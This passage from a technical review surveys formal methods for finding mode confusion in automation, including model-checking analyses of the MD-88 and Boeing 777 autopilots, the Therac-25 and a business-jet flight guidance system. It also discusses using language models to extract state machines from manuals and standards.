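A button that locked physically would avoid this, because the pilot would feel that it had not moved. The designers could also make the button disarm the capture and return the autopilot to vertical speed mode. The two machines would then agree in all seven states, even with a separate user model, though there might be other reasons not to build an autopilot that way.

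### What the hand analysis missed

Rushby found two problems in the repaired designs. Leveson and Palmer's specification contains the altitude hold problem, which they did not report. The capture button problem does not arise there in the same form, because their button is pushed in or pulled out. They had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals of the system and left the decision to the designers.

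However, whether the altitude hold problem is a real surprise depends on the user model. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) presented the same episode with a different user model, which has three states: the aircraft is holding altitude, a capture is active, or neither. It has only one state for holding altitude, so it does not distinguish whether the pilot had already armed a capture. A pilot who thought this way would have no reason to expect the capture to survive a press of the altitude hold button, and Leveson and Palmer's repair would not surprise them. Rushby considered several interpretations of the button reasonable and did not know what the real aircraft did.

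The search is most useful here because it raises a question the designers had not asked. They would then have to decide what the altitude hold button should do and make sure pilots knew. Leveson's group came to a similar view about the need for a user model. In 1997, Leveson and Palmer presented it as an advantage that analysts could work directly from the software requirements without extra modelling. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, later said that study had shown that analysts could identify such errors only by adding a simple model of how the operator views the software to the software specification.

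### A pilot who forgets

At Dill's suggestion, Rushby also modelled a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether the capture is armed. He added a rule called "whoops", which can flip the value of ideal capture at any moment. With no other change, Murphi found many errors.

Rushby then added a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed. Before each of the four actions, the pilot looks at the light and sets ideal capture to match it. He also relaxed the test so that the two machines had to agree only immediately after a pilot's action, when the pilot needs to predict what the aircraft will do next. Murphi found no errors in this version. The pilot could still be wrong between actions, but looking at the light corrected the mistake before it affected anything.

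The light helps only a pilot who looks at it every time, and the crew of flight 214 overlooked the word HOLD on their displays. Rushby's rules also treat looking at the light and pressing the button as a single step, so nothing can happen between them. In Palmer's episode, the mode changed between the two. The repaired design would tolerate a delay between looking and pressing better than the original, because the capture stays armed and the light stays on as the aircraft nears its target.

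### How far to trust the result

Rushby said that he meant his model to explain the method and did not know whether it matched the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot. None of his versions had more than 14 states, but he said that model checkers routinely handle tens of millions of states in hardware and communication protocols. That is a good reason to think the search would scale, though a manufacturer would still have to confirm that each transition in the model matched the aircraft.

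Hindsight is a bigger problem, because Rushby knew about the captain's mistake before he wrote the user model and could choose beliefs that would reproduce it. In *Modeling the Human in Human Factors* (2001), he reported that plausible mental models had also exposed known surprises in the autopilots of the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. Those analyses were also done in hindsight, and he acknowledged that the next step was to predict flaws during design. The mismatches in the repaired MD-88 models are better evidence, because nobody had reported them before the search found them. But the repaired designs existed only on paper, so no pilot could have confirmed the mismatches.

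Rushby never claimed that a clean result proves a design free of surprises. He did argue that a complete search of a simplified model finds more problems than partial testing, but his evidence came from hardware and protocols, where engineers have specifications for every component. Analysts have no such specification for a pilot, so they have to guess at the pilot's mental model. The final MD-88 repair shows how easily a "no error" result can depend on an assumption about the pilot that the analyst did not mean to make.

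The most persistent objection is that nobody can observe a mental model. Bredereke and Lankenau add that mental models change as people learn and forget, and that during a task people use a simplified version of what they know in the long term. Two decades after Rushby's work, Wang and Pinto still called it a challenge to extract an accurate mental model from an operator.

Rushby originally replied that a user model only has to be plausible. In 2001 he went further, arguing that most reported surprises come from designs so poor that no plausible mental model could represent them accurately, so even a generic model will expose the fault. Bredereke and Lankenau, who took the mental model for their wheelchair study from an interview, largely accepted this. They thought an imperfect model was still useful because a problem it reveals might recur with other people.

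The stronger reply does not fit the MD-88 very well. The display showed both of the machine model's variables, the pitch mode and the arming setting, so a pilot could have an accurate mental model by learning one more rule, that any change of pitch mode during altitude capture cancels the capture. The rule is easy to state, though a pilot might well forget it or have no time to apply it. The original reply is enough here, since a competent pilot could well hold the two beliefs in Rushby's user model.

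Rushby also proposed a way to make the choice of user model less arbitrary, based on work by the psychologist Denis Javaux. Javaux suggested that pilots leave training with fairly detailed mental models, which experience simplifies as pilots forget transitions they rarely encounter and merge similar rules. On the MD-88, a pilot who had often turned the vertical speed wheel during a climb without losing the capture might well assume that turning it would be just as harmless a few seconds later, during altitude capture.

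Rushby suggested that a program could apply both simplifications to a model based on the manual. Designers would check the detailed model against the automation first, then the simplified one, and change the automation until both passed. The aim would be a design that pilots could still predict after forgetting some of their training.

Experts can also help decide what a pilot needs to remember. *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design* (Crow, Javaux and Rushby, 2000) describes a study in which seven Airbus instructors and test pilots assessed 268 possible mode transition scenarios on the A340. They rated each condition that a transition depended on from 1 to 4, according to how important it was for safety that the pilot knew about it. Conditions that averaged below 2.5 could be left out of the minimal model. For example, the limits on pitch and bank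 angle for engaging both autopilots together averaged 1.5, so they were removed.

The experts agreed about some transitions and differed widely about others. Crow and colleagues noted that the experts had relied on their own experience and on incidents they remembered, so they could have missed unusual cases. They proposed using a model checker to test whether the resulting minimal model was safe. This would check the experts' judgement of what pilots can safely be unaware of, but it would not show what pilots actually believe.

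Even a correct user model represents only a small part of a pilot's thinking. Rushby acknowledged that his method does not cover difficulty in recalling the right mental model or excessive demands on attention. Bredereke and Lankenau also cite Hourizi and Johnson's criticism that operators tend to notice information that confirms the mode they already believe they are in. The "whoops" rule can model a pilot who forgets, but a different rule would be needed to model one who looks at the light and sees what they expect.

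## Changing the target altitude during capture: what a pilot must be able to know

An MD-88 pilot who knew one more rule could have predicted the lost capture. Asaf Degani, then at NASA, and Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel found a surprise in another airliner's autopilot that an extra rule would not always prevent. If the pilot changes the target altitude while the aircraft is levelling off, the outcome depends on the altitude at which the levelling off began, which no display shows.

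Degani and Heymann developed their method in a series of papers between 2000 and 2007. Like Rushby, they run a user model alongside a machine model, but they also model what the interface lets the operator perceive. An analyst can then tell whether the operator lacks a rule, which a manual could supply, or a fact, which has to come from the display.

### Knowing enough for the task

Combéfis (2013), in *A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, describes a comparison with four elements: a machine model, a user model, a task specification and an interface. The task specification states what the operator has to accomplish, such as following mode changes or keeping the machine out of forbidden states. The interface determines which machine events the operator perceives.

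Operators seldom need to know exactly which state a machine is in. Degani and Heymann therefore sort the machine's states into classes that matter for the task. If the task is to stop a climb at the right altitude, every state in which the autopilot will level the aircraft off can go into one class. The operator only has to know which class the machine is in now and which class it will enter after the next event.

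The operator can tell which observed event has happened. Masked events look alike, so the operator notices that one of them has happened but cannot tell which. The operator does not perceive unobserved events.

In the composite model, called a masked synchronous product, the machine model and the user model both change state after an observed event. Both also change state after a masked event, but the user model receives only the signal that the masked events share. After an unobserved event, only the machine model changes state.

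### A heater with five states

A hypothetical heater illustrates this. Pressing Start normally makes it heat up, but sometimes a safety cut-out trips and the heater stays cold. Both events make the same click. A timer can also arm itself silently and later turn the heater on with a chime.

| State | Condition | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cold | Start heats it (click, to 2); Start trips the cut-out (click, to 4); timer arms (silent, to 3) |
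| 2 | Hot | Heating ends (chime, to 1) |
| 3 | Cold, timer armed | Timer starts the heating (chime, to 5) |
| 4 | Cold, cut-out tripped | Cut-out resets (chime, to 1) |
| 5 | Hot, on the timer | Heating ends (chime, to 1) |

The operator wants to know whether the heater is hot. States 2 and 5 make up the hot class, and states 1, 3 and 4 make up the cold class. The user model has two states, A for cold and B for hot. A click moves it from A to B, and a chime moves it from B to A.

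Both models start in the pair 1A, from which three events are possible:

| Event | What the operator perceives | New pair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start heats the heater | Click | 2B | Both hot |
| Start trips the cut-out | Click | 4B | Error state |
| Timer arms | Nothing | 3A | Blocking state |

In 4B the heater is cold, but the user model's answer is "hot". In 3A the user model's answer is correct for the moment, but the heater can chime in state 3, and the user model has no transition for a chime from a cold heater. If it does chime, the operator hears a sound that should be impossible, and the heater becomes hot.

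A better manual could fix 3A by explaining that a chime from a cold heater means the timer has turned it on. The user model would then move from A to B at the chime, giving the pair 5B, in which both states are hot.

No manual could fix 4B, because a user model changes state only in response to what the operator perceives. The operator perceives the same click whether the heater heats up or the cut-out trips, so the user model must end up in the same state in both cases and will be wrong in one of them. A third state meaning "hot or cold" would avoid the error, but the operator still wouldn't know which it was.

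For any machine, if two sequences of events look identical to the operator but leave the machine in different classes, every user model fails on at least one of them. The designer then has to change the machine or its interface, for example by adding a buzz when the cut-out trips. The MD-88 passes this test for a pilot with time to read the display, because the display changed when the capture disarmed.

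### The altitude at which capture began

In Degani and Heymann's example, the pilot needs to know whether the airliner will level off at the selected altitude or keep climbing without limit. Suppose the pilot selects a new altitude after the autopilot has begun altitude capture. If the new altitude is above the one at which capture began, the autopilot takes the aircraft to it. If it is below, the autopilot abandons the capture and the aircraft keeps climbing without limit.

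Suppose two aircraft are climbing towards 10,000 feet. The first began its capture at 9,000 feet, and the second, which was climbing more slowly, began at 9,400. As each passes 9,500 feet, a controller asks for 9,200 and the pilot sets the selector to that altitude. Although both pilots made the same selection at the same altitude and in the same mode, the first aircraft goes to 9,200 feet and the second keeps climbing.

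Turning the selector is therefore like pressing Start on the heater. The machine model has two events, "new altitude ahead of the starting point" and "new altitude behind it", and the interface masks the difference. Even if a manual stated the rule and a pilot memorised it, the pilot would still lack the number needed to apply it.

This conclusion depends on what the analyst assumes a pilot can see and remember. The display shows when capture begins, so a pilot could read the altimeter at that moment and remember the altitude. But the pilot would have to notice every capture as it began, and pilots often miss mode changes even when the display shows them. It is hardly reasonable to rely on a pilot's memory for a number that the aircraft could display.

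Airlines could also train pilots to avoid the problem without predicting the outcome, by having them select a new vertical mode whenever they change the target altitude during capture and then confirm that a limit is in force. This might work well, but it adds a task when the crew has just received a new clearance. Designers could remove the need for this procedure by making the outcome depend on the aircraft's current altitude, which pilots can see, or by displaying whether the climb has a limit.

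A pilot's report to NASA's voluntary reporting system describes a similar event. The crew was climbing to 27,000 feet and had just left 26,500 when a controller cleared them to descend to 24,000. The autopilot had already entered capture when the first officer selected the new altitude, and the aircraft kept climbing slowly. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude. They were at 28,500 feet, 1,500 feet above their original limit and 4,500 feet above the new one.

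The incident confirms that selecting a new altitude during capture could lead to an unlimited climb, but it is weaker evidence that pilots need to know where capture began. A capture for 27,000 feet would almost certainly have begun well above 24,000, so a pilot who knew the rule could have predicted the result without knowing the exact starting altitude. Better training might therefore have helped this crew, but it would not help a pilot who selects an altitude close to the one where capture began, as in the example of the two aircraft.

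### Merging states to find what the operator needs

So far the analyst has had to supply a user model and an interface before checking them. In 2007, Heymann and Degani published an algorithm that derives both from the machine model and the task classes. The result must be correct, meaning that an operator who follows it can always perform the task, and succinct, so that the operator has as little as possible to remember.

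The algorithm looks for machine states that the operator never needs to tell apart. Two states are incompatible if they belong to different classes, or if the same event can occur in both and leads to an incompatible pair of states. The algorithm repeats the second test until it finds no more incompatible pairs.

It then gathers the machine's states into as few sets as possible. All the states in a set must be compatible, and each event must lead from the states in one set into a single set. These sets become the states of the user model. The interface has to signal an event only if the operator needs it to follow the machine from one set to another, and it can use the same signal for events the operator never needs to distinguish.

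This gives three sets of states for the heater once a buzz is added for the cut-out. States 2 and 5 can merge because the heater is hot in both and becomes cold at the next chime. States 1 and 3 must share a set because the timer arms silently. State 4 is also cold but cannot join them, because a chime leaves the heater cold in state 4 but makes it hot in state 3. The smallest adequate user model therefore has states for cold, hot and tripped, one more than the user model in the example.

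A machine can have several smallest user models of equal size, because compatible states can sometimes be grouped in more than one way. The algorithm cannot determine which one a person would find most natural. It also takes the task classes as given, so if the analyst leaves out a distinction that matters to the operator, the user model may omit it too.

### Full control

Combéfis extended the method in a thesis that Charles Pecheur supervised at the Université catholique de Louvain. His thesis work included two internships at NASA's Ames Research Center. Heymann and Degani had concentrated on predicting modes, but Combéfis wanted operators to be able to predict which actions the machine would accept and which signals it might give, whether or not the mode had changed.

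His models distinguish commands, which the operator performs, from observations, which the machine produces and the operator perceives. They also include internal transitions, which the operator neither controls nor perceives. Let *s* be the machine's state and *u* the user model's state. A user model gives full control if both of these conditions hold in every pair the two can reach:

commands possible in *s* = commands possible in *u*

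observations possible in *s* ⊆ observations possible in *u*

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. The user model may therefore include observations that never occur, but it must include every observation that can occur. In his coffee machine example, a customer who thinks a free coffee is possible comes to no harm if none appears, but a customer who does not know that the machine can signal that it is empty will be surprised by the signal.

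The rule for commands is stricter. The user model must not contain a command that the machine will refuse, because a customer who believes that the machine will accept a second coin when it won't may become confused. The model must also contain every command the machine does accept. Not knowing about a feature causes no surprise by itself, but he wants the operator to be able to use the whole system. He also offers a looser version for manuals that deliberately cover only part of a machine.

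"Possible" commands include those that become available only after the machine completes an internal transition. A button that the user model lists as possible may therefore do nothing at first. The models do not represent how long these transitions take, so an operator whose user model gives full control can still press a button too early.

### When no user model is adequate

For some machines, no user model can give full control. This happens when the same sequence of commands and observations can lead to two states that accept different commands. Whatever the user model predicts after that sequence will be wrong for one of the states.

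A television decoder in Combéfis's thesis has this problem. After the viewer presses "on", the decoder either connects to the internet or fails to connect, and it doesn't indicate which. The viewer can select a channel only if it has connected. Combéfis solves the problem by making the decoder signal a successful connection.

The heater fails the same test even with its new buzz. Start works in state 1 but does nothing in state 3, and the timer silently moves the heater from one to the other. This did not matter when the only question was whether the heater was hot, but it could surprise someone who expects Start to work.

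A video recorder is a less obvious case. If the user presses "play" when very little tape is left, the recorder may start playing, or it may already have reached the end and begun to rewind. The pause button works only while the tape is playing. He suggests a signal when the recorder changes from playing to rewinding, though he thinks the surprise may not be very harmful.

Designers can always repair such a machine by adding signals that distinguish the states, but the operator must then notice and interpret each new signal. Where the silent transition isn't needed, removing it would avoid this extra work.

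To check for mode confusion, he adds to each state an imaginary command named after that state's mode. Two states that look the same to the operator but have different modes then accept different commands, so the ordinary test for full control detects the confusion.

He applied this to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients lethal doses in the 1980s. The machine could deliver an electron beam or X-rays, and X-rays required a device called a spreader between the beam and the patient. In the accident he describes, the operator selected X-rays by mistake, switched to the electron beam and fired. The spreader had moved away, but the beam was still set for X-rays because changing it took eight seconds.

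His model of the machine had 68 states and 244 transitions. The first search failed because the beam setting reset silently after the operator selected X-rays, confirmed and fired. The operator could not know whether the machine was still in X-ray mode. Once the reset was visible, the algorithm produced an adequate user model with 12 states and 47 transitions.

In this model, the operator could also perceive the end of the eight-second delay. When he hid that event from the operator, the search failed again, on a sequence in which the operator switches from X-rays to the electron beam and back. He knew about the accident before he built the analysis, so this result is not a prediction, but it shows that whether an adequate user model exists can depend on whether the operator can perceive a single event.

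### Computing the smallest user model

Combéfis developed three algorithms that find a smallest user model giving full control. One of them starts by grouping machine states that accept the same commands into blocks. It then splits any block from which the same action leads into different blocks, and stops when no further split is needed. Similar procedures are used to compute bisimulation, a relation between states whose behaviour an outside observer cannot distinguish.

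His version is more tolerant because it lets states with different observations share a block. For example, if the machine beeps after a command in one state and flashes after it in another, the user model can allow "a beep or a flash" in both cases, so the operator does not have to know which state the machine was in. If the algorithm has to split a block but one state belongs on both sides of the split, the machine has no adequate user model, and the algorithm reports the action responsible.

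Another algorithm uses automata learning, in which a learner works out a state machine by putting sequences of commands and observations to a teacher. The teacher has access to the machine model and gives one of three answers. It accepts a sequence that the machine can carry out and rejects one containing a command that the machine might not execute. It answers "don't care" if the sequence contains an observation that the machine would never produce at that point, because the user model may include it or leave it out.

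The learner builds a candidate user model from these answers. The teacher then searches for a sequence on which the candidate breaks the conditions for full control. If it finds one, it returns the sequence as a counterexample, and the learner tries again. The learner can settle the "don't care" answers in whatever way produces the smallest model.

The remaining algorithm sorts all sequences into the same three groups directly from the machine model and then minimises the result. He ran all three on the same computer, with limits of 4 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes. This table compares the block-splitting and learning algorithms on four of his seven examples:

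| Machine | Machine model: states / transitions | User model: states / transitions | Time by splitting blocks | Time by learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle transmission | 8 / 20 | 5 / 14 | 0.025 s | 0.075 s |
| Therac-25 | 136 / 448 | 24 / 83 | 0.375 s | 1.9 s |
| Air conditioner with two settings each for temperature and humidity | 13,608 / 44,748 | 222 / 834 | 2.7 s | No result |
| Air conditioner with five settings each | 194,400 / 650,880 | 1,080 / 4,500 | 49 s | No result |

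Splitting blocks was usually faster and was the only method to finish on both air conditioners. Learning was slower than splitting blocks on every example, but in principle a learning algorithm needs only answers to its queries, which makes it attractive when nobody has a complete model of the machine.

People can use an air conditioner without memorising 1,080 states because the display shows the temperature. He therefore also built models in which the operator can read some of the machine's variables. For a microwave oven, the user model needed eight states if the user could see nothing, four if the user could see whether the door was open, and two if the user could instead see what the oven was doing, such as cooking or waiting for a time.

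### Fragments of a Boeing 777 autopilot

The largest test used a model of the Boeing 777's autopilot that was built in a design tool called ADEPT and had 38 tables of rules. The full model was too large to analyse, so Combéfis selected a few tables and narrowed the ranges of their variables.

The smallest fragment covered the knob for selecting airspeed. He limited the speed to five values, from 248 to 252 knots, which gave a machine model with 9 states and 16 transitions. If the pilot could not see the selected speed, the smallest user model had 5 states and 8 transitions. The pilot would have to count turns of the knob to know when it had reached its limit. If the speed was displayed, one state was enough. The five states come from the number of speeds he kept in the model, so they are weak evidence about the aircraft.

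A larger fragment combined four tables that control airspeed and heading. It had 7,680 states and 66,242 transitions, of which 8,697 were silent. The algorithm still found an adequate user model with 25 states, because none of the silent transitions changed which commands the pilot could use. He then varied which values the pilot could see:

| Values visible to the pilot | User model states | User model transitions |
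|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 180 |
| Airspeed target | 21 | 180 |
| Lateral target | 46 | 360 |
| Selected lateral target | 146 | 1,080 |
| All variables except the tables' mode outputs | 1 | 10,270 |

He proposes the number of states as a measure of how hard a system is to control, which designers could use to compare alternatives. These results are a reason to use that measure carefully. The model with one state has 10,270 transitions, each with a condition on the displayed values, so it is probably not the easiest for pilots to learn. Displaying the lateral target also made the user model larger, although it gave the pilot more information.

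In the same fragment, he found a possible mode confusion. When the pilot presses the airspeed knob, the autopilot enters a mode that holds the current airspeed. It can then change silently to a mode that maintains the airspeed target. No user model can track this change unless the pilot can see another variable that distinguishes the two modes.

A pilot might not care about the difference, because pressing the knob appears to set the target to the current airspeed, so both modes would have the same target speed. ADEPT does not label modes explicitly, and he treated every output of a table as a separate mode. With Degani and Heymann's task classes, an analyst could put both modes in one class if the difference did not affect what the pilot had to do.

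Combéfis made the model smaller by shortening the ranges of variables. This can remove real behaviour, so a search that finds no problem does not rule one out in the full autopilot. The extra behaviour that Rushby left in his MD-88 model does not carry this risk. Combéfis considered replacing numbers with categories such as "negative", "zero" and "positive", but this would have added impossible sequences and false alarms.

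None of the fragments included the vertical modes, so the analysis did not cover altitude capture or the flight level change mode that the pilot selected on flight 214.

### Building user models from manuals

A manual contains a kind of user model, since it describes how the machine should respond. Combéfis translated part of a microwave oven's manual into a state machine by hand and checked it against a model of the oven. The first search failed immediately because the section on cooking did not mention that the user could open the door before doing anything else. Another part of the manual did, so he added that action. Further searches showed that he also had to add the signal at the end of cooking and a use of the stop button.

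The last search found a real contradiction. According to the manual, someone who opens the door during cooking must close it and press Start to continue, but the oven in the model resumed cooking as soon as the door closed. Adding a sentence to the manual would not be enough, and either the existing instruction or the oven had to change.

Translating a long manual by hand takes time, and language models can now do similar work. Recent examples come from communication protocols, whose written standards specify which messages a device may send in each state. *An Agentic Flow for Finite State Machine Extraction using Prompt Chaining* (Wael, Maklad and colleagues, 2025) presents FlowFSM, a system of language-model agents that reads internet standards. The agents identify the transitions in a document and use a chain of prompts to build a structured set of rules.

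*Automated Extraction of Protocol State Machines from 3GPP Specifications* (2025) applies language models to the standards for mobile networks. Its procedure extracts the states, then the transitions, and then cleans up the result. Some standards name their states explicitly, but others use phrases such as "any state" or "some state". When information was missing, the language models sometimes invented states called "Unknown" or "Undefined".

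These projects produce machine models for security analysis and do not examine what an operator believes. An analyst could adapt the approach by extracting one state machine from the manual and another from the engineering specification, and running the two together. This would automate most of the microwave analysis and make it practical to repeat the check whenever the software or the manual changed.

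The main risk is that a language model could fill gaps in the manual while translating it. Anyone who has used a microwave oven knows that its door can be opened at any time, and a language model could add this fact to the user model even though the manual's section on cooking omits it. The search would then miss the omission. A plausible transition that the manual never mentions is also harder to notice than an invented state called "Unknown". More capable models may be more likely to fill such gaps correctly, which would help with a machine model but defeat the purpose of checking a manual. Analysts could reduce the risk by requiring a passage from the manual for every transition.

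Even an exact translation of a manual describes an operator who has read and remembered all of it. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) starts from simulated behaviour instead. HCPS stands for human-cyber-physical systems, in which people and computer-controlled machines work together. The person is simulated in ACT-R, a cognitive architecture, meaning software that reproduces processes such as memory and attention. An automata-learning algorithm then builds a state machine from the simulated person's actions.

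The method then searches for a strategy that lets the automation reach its goals whatever this learned state machine does. If it finds none, the researchers refine the model of the person or change what the automation can do. If it finds one, they test it with the full ACT-R simulation, in case the state machine left out something important.

Combéfis used learning to work out what an ideal operator must know about a machine. The newer method uses it to describe a simulated operator's behaviour, including behaviour that an ideal operator would avoid. This is closer to what a designer needs to predict surprises, but the final test compares the learned model only with the ACT-R simulation. If the simulated operator detects a mode change that real pilots usually miss, the learned model may reproduce that error.

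## A business-jet flight guidance system: searching for confusing design features

Leveson and Palmer analysed the MD-88's autopilot without a user model. They searched its specification for "predictable error forms", which are design features that contribute to operators' mistakes.

NASA and Rockwell Collins worked out how to do much of this search by computer, in a project whose papers appeared between 1998 and 2003. They started from six categories of features that Leveson and colleagues had published in 1997.

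### Six kinds of confusing feature

The same input can have different effects in different modes of a machine. On the Airbus A320, pilots used one knob and one window to set either a vertical speed or a flight path angle, and a push button switched between the two. The window displayed a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33" and a much gentler descent, at an angle of 3.3 degrees, as "-3.3". In January 1992, an A320 approaching Strasbourg descended at about 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain. The crew may have confused the two settings, but according to *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a web page by the RVS research group in Bielefeld, investigators never established how the descent began. The French Commission of Investigation recommended that the window show the two values in unambiguous units and that the target also appear on the pilots' main displays.

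Indirect mode changes are another category. Rodriguez and colleagues give an example from a flight management system loosely based on the MD-11's, with many details made up. If the aircraft exceeds a speed limit during a programmed descent, the automation can level it off until it slows to three knots below the limit, then resume the descent. A message about the speed appears and disappears, but the mode display stays the same throughout.

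Inconsistent behaviour means the machine follows a rule in some modes but not in others. An Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse in 1994, during a test flight with a simulated engine failure, after the autopilot unexpectedly switched to its altitude acquisition mode. Butler and colleagues note that this was the only mode without protection against extreme pitch.

Designers also limit operators' authority, usually to keep them from putting the system in a hazardous state. Such a limit can block a manoeuvre that a pilot needs in an emergency. Joshi and colleagues treat ignored commands as a special case of these limits. In the specification they studied, for example, the vertical speed switch does nothing while the aircraft follows the glideslope to a runway.

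An unintended side effect is something an action does in addition to what the operator wanted. For example, in the same specification, a pilot who turns the vertical speed wheel while the autopilot is holding an altitude also cancels the altitude hold.

The last category is lack of feedback. In *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis*, Miller and Potts (1999) found that the main display looked the same whether the pilot had armed navigation mode or approach mode, and only the lamps beside the two buttons differed.

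The categories overlap. Miller and Potts listed the vertical speed wheel as an input interpreted differently in different modes, because in some modes turning it changes only a target value. The overlap would matter for counting the features in each category, but it does little harm in a search, where finding the same feature twice only wastes time.

### A realistic system that never flew

A flight guidance system compares the aircraft's position, speed and attitude with the desired ones and calculates how the aircraft should pitch and roll. If the autopilot is engaged, it moves the control surfaces to follow this guidance. A flight director shows the same guidance as cues on the pilot's main display, with the names of the active modes at the top. One lateral mode and one vertical mode are active at a time, and the project studied the rules that determine which modes those are.

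Rockwell Collins had written the specification by combining and simplifying several real systems for business jets and commuter aircraft. The specification left out sensor failures and the more complex vertical navigation modes. According to Miller and Potts, 74% of the errors in the 184 mode-awareness reports collected at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology involved vertical navigation, so the project tested its methods on an easier system than the ones that caused pilots the most trouble.

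The team first connected an executable version of the rules to a mock-up of the cockpit. Pilots, engineers and human factors specialists could press a button and watch the modes change, and every demonstration started a lively debate. The mock-up also revealed an inconsistency that several inspections of the specification had missed. When lateral approach mode is armed, it takes control immediately and the other lateral modes switch off, but when vertical approach mode is armed, a different vertical mode remains in control.

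The team rewrote the rules for PVS, a theorem prover from SRI International, to cover the sequences that nobody tried on the mock-up. They did this by hand, so a proof about the PVS version might not hold for the mock-up.

Luettgen and Carreno (1999) then modelled the system in three model checkers, including Murphi, which Rushby used for the MD-88, and found that the tools had complementary strengths. In *A methodology for improving mode awareness in flight guidance design*, Miller, Barber and colleagues (2002) compiled a checklist of confusing features from the literature and applied it to the specification without automated analysis. Joshi and colleagues returned to automated tools in 2003, using software that translated the specification for both PVS and the model checker NuSMV.

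### Trying to prove a false statement

Engineers normally use a theorem prover to confirm statements they believe are true. The team also used it on statements they expected to be false, because how a proof fails can be informative. Joshi and colleagues called this exploration rather than verification.

To find indirect mode changes, Miller and Potts asserted that there were none. In words, their lemma was:

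for every valid state *s* and every event *e*: if *e* is not a crew input, *e* does not change any mode in *s*

A valid state is one that satisfies the basic rules of the design, such as having the flight director on whenever the autopilot is engaged. PVS breaks the lemma into cases and proves the ones that hold. Each case left unproved lists the conditions under which the lemma fails.

In one of the cases that Butler and colleagues could not prove, the aircraft exceeded its maximum speed while the flight director was off. PVS would have had to show that this event did not change the state of pitch mode, but the overspeed turned the flight director on and activated both roll mode and pitch mode. Butler and colleagues had thus found an indirect mode change through the failed proof.

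Miller and Potts found three events that caused one:

- The aircraft exceeds its maximum speed while the flight director is off or its cues are hidden.
- Navigation mode has been armed for a required minimum time.
- Navigation mode captures the signal it was waiting for and starts to follow it.

They thought that a crew could hardly detect the change caused by the minimum time, and that it probably should not count as a mode change. After listing all three as exceptions, they had a new lemma that no other indirect mode changes exist. They could rerun the proof whenever someone edited the model, and it would fail if the edit had introduced another indirect mode change.

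The same technique found seven crew inputs that the system ignored. With those seven listed as exceptions, PVS proved in a little over a minute that the system ignored no others.

The contents of such a list depend on how the analyst defines the feature. Miller and Potts counted an input as ignored if it changed no mode, so their list included turning the vertical speed wheel in pitch mode, even though this sets the pitch angle. Joshi and colleagues later proposed a better definition, which counts an input as ignored if it causes no visible change in the system's state.

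The list also omitted an input because the PVS model was incomplete. In vertical speed mode, the wheel should change the target speed without changing the mode, so this input belonged on the list by the original definition. The team had not yet added that rule to the model, which switched to pitch mode instead.

### Finding every way into roll mode

Sarter and Woods had found that most difficulties with modes arose in unusual situations where time was short, so a committee of engineers, pilots and human factors specialists chose three "off-normal" modes for closer study. One was roll mode, the default lateral mode, which the pilot never selects directly. It takes over when another lateral mode switches off, so the system can enter it in many ways.

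Joshi and colleagues began with 19 known ways to enter roll mode and checked that each one worked. Many had exceptions. For example, pressing the flight level change switch while the mode display was off activated roll mode, unless one of the pilots pressed the heading switch at the same time, in which case the system entered heading mode. The team added such conditions until all 19 statements were true.

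They then tried to prove there was no other way into roll mode. The proof failed and revealed two more, which brought the complete list to 21. None was surprising in retrospect, but people who knew the specification well had been unable to list them all themselves.

The number 21 depends partly on how the analysts grouped the conditions. NuSMV finds one counterexample at a time, and the analyst has to recognise when several have the same cause. PVS leaves all the violations as unproved cases, and the analyst chooses how finely to divide them. A different team might have counted 15 or 30, but its list would still have had to cover the same situations.

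Joshi and colleagues usually needed less effort with NuSMV, because the mode rules consist almost entirely of on/off values and short lists of named states, which suit a model checker. To their surprise, PVS often ran a finished proof faster.

### A switch that depends on the other pilot's display

To find side effects, the team wrote down what each button should do to each part of the system and tried to prove it. When a proof failed, they corrected the description and tried again. They proved in a few seconds that pressing the flight director switch never affects the autopilot.

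The effect of this switch on the mode display was more complicated, and they needed several attempts to describe it. Each pilot has a flight director, and the names of the modes appear if either one is on. If the names are off, pressing the switch turns them on. If they are already on, they stay on when at least one of these conditions is true, and otherwise disappear:

| Condition | Where the pilot can see it |
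|---|---|
| The pilot's own flight director was off before the press | Own display |
| The autopilot is engaged | Own display |
| The aircraft is above its maximum speed | Visual alarm, with a sound |
| The other pilot's flight director is on | Only on the other pilot's display |

The last condition creates a hidden mode. A pilot could press the switch on two occasions when their own display looked identical, and the mode names might disappear on only one of those occasions.

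Joshi and colleagues thought that this was probably not a significant source of mode confusion. That seems right for this system, where the only consequence is that some names stay on a display. But on flight 214, the effect of switching off one flight director also depended on the other pilot's flight director, and as a result the autothrottle stayed in HOLD. Whether this kind of feature is trivial or dangerous depends on what else the switch affects.

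In this method's test for hidden modes, the analyst checks whether the pilot has enough information to predict the effect of each input. The method has no user model, but the analyst still assumes that the pilot knows all the rules, reads everything on their own display, and remembers what it showed a twentieth of a second earlier, before it last refreshed. An explicit user model of the kind Degani and Heymann used would let the analyst assume a less knowledgeable pilot.

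### Comparing any two states

Joshi and colleagues also proved that the system gave distinct annunciations for distinct modes. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be any two states:

if the modes in *s*₁ and *s*₂ differ, the annunciations in *s*₁ and *s*₂ differ

They could not write this statement for NuSMV, whose properties are temporal logic formulas that describe a state and the states that can follow it. For the remote control, such a formula could express that the lamp for the set-top box comes on after every press of "box". But *s*₁ and *s*₂ may come from unrelated flights, and neither has to lead to the other. PVS's logic allows statements about any pair of states. An analyst could also give a model checker two copies of the machine and have it check every pair, although this squares the number of states.

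The team built the proof from lemmas, one for each mode. For roll mode, the system sends the display two relevant signals, one for whether roll mode is active and one for whether the mode names are on. The first signal is off when roll mode is inactive or the names are hidden. The lemma is therefore that if two states differ in roll mode, at least one of the two signals differs. Together, the lemmas imply the theorem.

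This theorem is compatible with the discovery of a hidden mode in the same system because it covers only the modes on the analysts' list. That list included the pilot's own flight director but not the other pilot's. Two states that differed only in the other pilot's flight director counted as having the same modes, so the theorem did not require their annunciations to differ.

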